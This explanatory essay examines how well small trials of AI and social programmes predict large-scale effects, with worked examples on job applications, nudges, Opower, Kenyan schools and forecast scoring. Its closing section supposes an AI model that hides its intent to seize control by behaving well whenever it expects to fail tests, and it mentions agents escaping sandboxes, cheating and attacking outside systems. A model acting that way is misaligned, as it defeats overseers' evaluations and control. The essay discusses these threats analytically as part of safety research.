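Whether a system can be withdrawn depends on who holds the model. Utah can end Nolla's permission at any time, and OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy when the regulator objected. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. A developer that wants to learn from a staged release therefore has to finish the stages before publishing the weights, if it publishes them at all.

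## How to test whether small studies predict large-scale effects

Small studies can predict some of AI's effects on society. Researchers can find out which by publishing predictions before a product spreads and checking them afterwards, but they have rarely done this for AI. Experience with social programmes suggests that small studies usually get the direction of an effect right but often exaggerate its size. They predict effects on individual users better than effects that depend on how many other people use the same product.

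### Five reasons a result may not carry over

The people or places in a study may be unusual, so its results may not hold elsewhere. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials in the 1990s of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. Hospitals and surgeons could take part only if they had experience with the operation and low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, but patients died more often at hospitals outside the trials, and some of them might have done better with drugs. Trials of AI have similar limits. The Swedish mammography trial relied on experienced radiologists in one country, and the programmers in METR's study knew their projects very well.

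Interference and equilibrium effects can also make small studies poor predictors of large-scale effects, even when the participants are typical. The trial of AI application letters described earlier would miss both the jobs that other applicants lose and any change in how employers choose applicants.

Trial results can also differ from economy-wide effects because people and firms adapt slowly. The economist Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that people in trials often get training and a task that suits the tool, whereas only 36% of workers in one survey felt properly trained to use AI. Firms that adopt a major new technology may become less productive at first, while they reorganise. A trial can therefore show gains years before they appear in the economy. But over ten years firms may redesign whole jobs around AI and gain more than any trial of the old jobs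 could show.

Finally, by the time a product reaches everyone, it will probably run on a more capable model than the one in the trial. The new model may only be better at the same tasks, but it may also do something the old one could not. For example, the model in the trial might help someone draft one job application letter, while a later model might find and apply for 500 jobs overnight, which would change how many applications each employer receives.

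Unusual sites and interference often make small studies too optimistic, but more capable models and long-run adaptation can make the true effect larger than the trial's. Researchers therefore have to measure the errors for each kind of effect instead of discounting every result.

### A town with 200 interviews

In an imaginary town, 1,000 equally qualified applicants compete for 200 interviews, so each has a 20% chance. An AI that improves applications raises the weight of an application from 1 to 1.5. Each applicant's chance of an interview is then

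200 × own weight / total weight of all applicants

If researchers give the AI to 100 of the 1,000 people, the total weight is 100 × 1.5 + 900 = 1,050. Those 100 people get interviews 28.6% of the time, and everyone else gets them 19.0% of the time. If all 1,000 have the AI, the total weight is 1,500 and everyone's chance is 20% again.

| Share with AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Gap in percentage points |
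|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20.0% | – |
| 10% | 28.6% | 19.0% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 8.0 |
| 90% | 20.7% | 13.8% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 20.0% | – | – |

The town as a whole gains nothing in any row, because the number of interviews stays at 200. Yet a trial within the town always finds a large benefit, even when 90% of applicants have the AI. Adding participants makes that estimate more precise but no more relevant to the effect on the whole town. Only a comparison with a town without AI shows that, at 90%, the people with AI are just 0.7 points better off than if it had never existed. The other 10% are 6.2 points worse off, so they have a strong reason to start using it too.

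Something similar may have happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some members an AI tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied five million letters, comparing workers who had access to the tool with workers who did not. They estimate that using the tool raised the chance of a reply from an employer from about 7% to 10.6%, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and the effect tapered off after two months. Over the same period, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and employers relied a little more on workers' past reviews. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, but they consider this result preliminary.

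The imaginary applicants are all equally good, so it doesn't matter which of them get interviews, but in a real market applicants differ and it does matter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) models how employers choose, using data from the same website. Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored letter took effort, and better workers tended to put in more. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The number of hires fell by only 1.5%, so counting hires alone would miss most of the change. The simulation assumes that letters become completely useless, which may be too pessimistic, since the correlation that Cui and colleagues measured fell only by half.

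Even the first users may not benefit. *Labor market signals* reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without leading to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

### Randomising towns as well as people

To measure what happens as more people adopt something, researchers can randomise twice. They first draw lots to decide what share of people in each town will get it, then draw lots within each town to decide who. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study a French programme that gave unemployed graduates under 30 intensive help finding work. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery assigned each area a different share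 of eligible graduates to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

Eight months later, among graduates who had been out of work at the start, those with an offer of help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas without one. An ordinary trial would have ended there, with a modest success. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas where the programme did not operate. In the notation used earlier for loneliness, where Y(a, s) is the average result for people with treatment a in a place where a share s has it, the calculation is

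Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)] = 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4

A gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent benefit seems to have come from some graduates getting jobs at the expense of others, which Crépon and colleagues call "a game of musical chairs". The estimate of 2.1 points is uncertain (significant only at the 10% level), but they concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

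The researchers in France could not show that the harm to other graduates grew as the share offered help rose. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share among all young job seekers by just 9.5 percentage points. Many graduates also turned the help down. A trial of AI for job applicants should therefore include nearly everyone who competes for the same jobs. It should also include places where work is scarce, since displacement in France was worst in weak labour markets. Researchers who ran such a trial only during a boom might wrongly conclude that nobody loses.

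Many places have to take part. Suppose the proportion of applicants who find work varies between towns with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between towns with no AI and towns where everyone has it, researchers need about 35 towns of each kind, however many people live in them. Testing five different shares, as in France, requires even more towns.

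A town is the wrong unit for studying some kinds of work. Programmers on Freelancer.com compete with people all over the world, so researchers would learn almost nothing about displacement by giving AI to half the programmers in one town. The website could instead randomise by type of job, giving AI to all bidders in some categories, half the bidders in others and none in the rest.

A new trial also can't include a town without AI, because people can use a free chatbot whatever the result of the lottery. It can only compare more AI with less. That comparison is still useful for predicting the effect of the next product, but it can't measure the full effect of products already in use, and it gets weaker each year as adoption widens.

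### What happened when other programmes grew

The largest comparison between small and large trials concerns nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial by two of the largest American government teams that design nudges, and analysed 126 trials with 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the proportion of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

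DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, so scale was not the main reason. The 2020 version of *RCTs to Scale* gives the median number of people per nudge as 484 in the journals and 10,006 in government. A trial of the typical journal size has a standard error of about 2.25 percentage points, so its result is statistically significant only if it is at least 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive result is at least three times too large. When researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be far too high, even if nobody was dishonest.

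This matters for AI because many trials have only dozens or hundreds of participants. Someone who compares the published trials with the effect on a whole country may attribute the difference to interference when the published results were already exaggerated. Researchers can address this fairly cheaply by registering every trial in advance and publishing all the results, as the two government teams did in their internal records.

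Allcott had better data, but early trials still failed to predict the results of later ones accurately. The American company Opower sends households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, electricity companies had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The first ten trials included 508,000 households around the country. Allcott used them to predict the results of the next 101, adjusting for known differences between the households, and overestimated the reduction in electricity use by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, that error would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

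The early sites were unusual in ways that made the reports work better. Companies in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted them sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save. The original test, with about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten Opower trials. The early sites for AI products will probably be unusual too, since the schools and hospitals that volunteer first are likely to be keen and well run. Repeating a trial at ten such places reduces random error but does not show how well the product would work at less enthusiastic ones.

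A programme that works in a small study can also fail when a different organisation runs it. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 128 schools to receive an extra teacher on a temporary contract, with 64 more schools for comparison. The charity World Vision managed the teachers in half of the 128 schools, and the government managed them in the other half, on identical contracts. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the schools where the charity managed the teachers, but did not rise measurably where the government did.

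The government paid teachers late more often than the charity did and made fewer monitoring visits. It was also about to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national union fought the plan, demanding permanent jobs and union wages. The dispute may have made teachers doubt that keeping their jobs depended on how well they taught. The charity, with 64 teachers, would never have provoked such a fight, but a school system that replaces some of its teaching with AI might.

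Bold and colleagues measured the loss while the trial was still small, by testing the organisation that would eventually run the programme alongside the one that usually runs trials. AI researchers could do the same, for example by having a company's engineers and an ordinary school district each run the same AI tutor in randomly chosen schools. The Kenyan result doesn't mean that every expansion will fail, since Bold and colleagues mention large deworming campaigns as a successful one.

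### Small and large results for AI

Work is the only area where many small trials and economy-wide data both exist. Most trials found that AI makes people more productive, though METR's first trial did not. According to Imas, customer service agents using AI resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and programmers at three companies completed 26% more code changes with AI. Estimates for whole industries are far lower. In a survey of company executives, AI's implied contribution to productivity in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

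These figures can all be right. Suppose AI cuts the time for a task by 25%, such tasks fill 20% of a user's week and 30% of workers use it. The economy then saves 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 1.5%, of its working time. The trial measures only the 25%. The other two figures must come from other sources, and if both doubled, the saving would be 6%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes two 2024 forecasts, one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula with different inputs and reached very different results. Both forecasts are published, so in a few years somebody can check which was closer.

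Economists disagree about whether the effect has reached national statistics. Imas wrote in March 2026 that revised American figures were showing signs of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve used mostly data up to June. They found small effects so far and thought that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. The second view seems safer for now, because productivity changes for many reasons and we can't observe the American economy without AI for comparison. Adoption is also still shallow. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that at most firms it mainly means paying for subscriptions.

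The trials may have been more seriously misleading about inequality. In them, AI has usually helped the least skilled workers most, which suggests that it narrows pay gaps. But outside trials, people choose whether to use it. Imas cites data showing that use is concentrated among better-paid office workers, and a survey in which managers used AI nearly twice as often as front-line staff. If the people who gain least per hour use AI for many more hours, it could widen pay gaps. A small trial would then have correctly measured how AI affects its users but suggested the wrong direction for inequality.

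The persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues agree with each other, but they did not compare whole electorates, so there is no large-scale result to check them against. DellaVigna and Linos note that when researchers repeated laboratory experiments and studies of television advertising, they typically found smaller effects. AI would probably also have a smaller effect in an election than in the trials, because rival campaigns would use it too. A two-stage trial could test this on a minor local issue. Researchers would invite different shares of residents in different towns to talk to an AI, then poll both those who had talked to it and those who had not. People who talked to it might pass on what they heard, in which case the ordinary trials have underestimated the effect.

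For dangerous biological skills, researchers can compare an artificial test with a realistic one. AI helped novices a great deal with computer-based questions, but it didn't measurably help them with the core tasks in Hong's laboratory, where the researchers had expected it to roughly double the success rate. Neither the computer-based test nor the researchers' judgement predicted the laboratory results. Even the laboratory test doesn't measure how many people would try to make a weapon and succeed, and nobody can run a trial of that.

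### Publishing the forecast first

Researchers should write down what they expect to happen before a product expands, because afterwards people can easily find a reason why the small study and the large result agree. The forecast should specify the outcome, the population, the share of people who will have the product, the version of the model and the date, and give a range as well as a best guess.

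Suppose researchers test an AI tutor in ten volunteer schools and find that it raises exam scores by 8 points. They think other schools will benefit less, so they forecast that if every school in a town has the tutor, scores will be 5 points higher after a year, with an 80% chance of a gain between 1 and 9. They also ask experienced teachers and education researchers who have not seen the trial for their own forecasts. A public registry stores both sets of forecasts until the results are in.

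The product then expands in steps. Of 100 towns that agree to take part, a lottery selects 10 to receive the tutor in the first year, 30 more in the second and the rest in the third. The lottery prevents the order from depending on how keen each town is. At the end of each year, researchers compare the towns that have the tutor with those still waiting, and publish a new forecast for the next step. Some towns should give the tutor to only half their schools, so that researchers can see whether the schools without it gain or lose.

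Effects on exam scores take a year to measure and effects on hiring could take several, so a six-month pause would not cover even one step. The model will probably also change during the expansion. If scores rise in the second year, researchers won't know whether wider use or a better tutor caused the rise. They could find out by keeping the original model running in a few randomly chosen towns, if the company agrees to maintain it.

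A government would have to accept some delay, and companies might refuse to let a lottery decide who can buy their product. The method is most realistic where a public body already controls access, as in schools, hospitals and job centres. A large website could also use the method without anyone's permission, because the site decides which users see a new feature.

### Scoring the forecasts

One correct forecast could be luck, so researchers need to score many. Four scores cover most of what matters.

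| Score | How to calculate it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | Share of effects that go in the predicted direction | 100% |
| Interval coverage | Share of large-scale results inside the 80% ranges | About 80% |
| Slope | b in: large effect = a + b × small effect | 1, with a = 0 |
| Gain over experts | 1 − (average error of forecasts from the study / average error of experts) | Close to 1 |

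Checking whether small studies correctly predict benefit or harm is the easiest test to understand, but also the easiest to pass by luck. If 14 of 20 products help people, someone who always predicts a benefit will be right 70% of the time without running any trials, so small studies must be right more often than that. Effects too close to zero to have a clear direction should not count.

Coverage shows whether researchers know how uncertain they are. They could cheat by giving enormous ranges, so the registry should also take width into account. A standard method for scoring an 80% range is to take its width and add ten times the distance between the range and any result that falls outside it. Lower scores are better. In the tutor example, the range would score 8, its width, if the result were 3 points. It would score 18 if the result were 0, which is one point below the range.

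The slope shows how much small-trial effects shrink or grow at large scale. With a slope of 0.5, a product whose trial effect is 10 points larger than another's will have a large-scale effect about 5 points larger. Small trials would still be useful in that case, because researchers could correct for the shrinkage. But they have to allow for chance in the small trials. If random error contributes as much to the differences between trial results as real differences do, the slope will be about 0.5 even when every true effect carries over perfectly.

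A slope can't be estimated from a single programme, but the ratio of its large-scale effect to its small-scale effect gives a rough idea of it. The ratio is 0.16 for both the nudges and stable employment in the French programme, using the net gain as the French programme's large-scale effect. In Kenya it is roughly zero. These cases became well known partly because their results were disappointing, so the average ratio across all programmes is probably higher.

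Gain over experts is the hardest test. A trial is worth its cost only if it gives a better answer than asking people who know the subject. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the results of the government nudges. The median guess was 4 points, an error of 2.6. Someone who had simply copied the average from journals would have guessed 8.7, an error of 7.3. The gain is therefore 1 − 7.3/2.6, or about −1.8, which means that the published trials were a much worse guide than the forecasters. People who designed nudges for a living did best of all, with a median guess of 1.95. (Many of the forecasters had probably read some of the published trials, so this was not a clean test of experts who had not seen the evidence.)

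AI has few experts of that kind, because hardly anyone has watched a product like this spread through a whole society. Trials may look better than the experts as a result, but that would be a low standard, and the experts should improve as results come in.

### What would count as failure

Researchers should set the standard before they see any results. For 20 forecasts of one kind of effect, small studies would fail if they predicted the effect's direction no more often than guessing the same direction every time, or if experts without the studies were just as accurate. Researchers should also check how many results fall inside the forecasts' 80% ranges. If each range really has an 80% chance of containing the result, 12 or fewer of the 20 results will fall inside their ranges in only about one set of forecasts in 30, so a count that low would mean the researchers were badly overconfident.

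Small studies with a low slope can still predict large-scale effects, unless the slope is close to zero or changes unpredictably. If trials of AI tutors had a slope of 0.4 with both the 2026 and 2027 models, school authorities could multiply each new result by 0.4 to estimate the large-scale effect and plan for it. If the slope went from 0.4 to 1.5, the 2026 correction would be useless for the 2027 models. Comparing slopes from year to year is the most direct test of whether small studies stop predicting large-scale effects when more capable models arrive.

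Researchers should assess the predictions separately for each kind of effect. Small studies may well predict AI's effects on learning but not on hiring, where other people's use of AI matters more. An average across both could hide a complete failure to predict one of them.

The scores could be misleading for two reasons. First, companies prefer to expand the products that did best in trials, and some of those did well by luck, so their results will tend to fall at larger scale even if nothing else goes wrong. Also expanding a few products with average results would show how much of the fall is due to luck. Second, a forecast can change what happens. If a trial predicts that a chatbot will harm learning and schools respond by restricting it, the harm may never appear and the forecast will look wrong. Researchers can partly avoid this by forecasting what will happen under stated rules and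 leaving out places that later change those rules.

### Catastrophes without a precedent

Each of these scores compares a forecast with a later outcome. A worldwide loss of control over AI has never happened, and if it did, the result would come too late to improve the next forecast. Researchers also cannot rely on extrapolating from tests of increasingly capable models, because the danger may begin only when a model can defeat the people supervising it.

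Passing small tests is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would sometimes fail them. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model would try to seize control if it could. If such a model would pass each small test 90% of the time, and a safe one always would, ten passes in a row reduce that chance to 8%. But if the dangerous model behaves well whenever it expects to fail, it will pass every small test too, and the chance stays at 20% however many tests are run. Tests for such a model have to look for something other than bad behaviour, for example by examining its internal activity.

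Researchers can still test whether small studies predict some large-scale effects. They can use a study of ten agents to forecast how often agents will escape from a sandbox when 1,000 run together, how quickly staff will notice, or how much a warning will reduce cheating, then check each forecast at the larger scale. They can also forecast near misses, such as attacks on outside systems, which have already happened and will probably happen again. If small studies predicted these outcomes well, people would have better reasons for their estimates of the larger danger.

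Inferring the risk of a catastrophe from a failed sandbox would still depend on argument. An estimate might multiply the chance that a model escapes, the chance that it then gains resources without anyone stopping it, and the chance that it uses them to do irreversible harm. Only the first is easy to test. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27.
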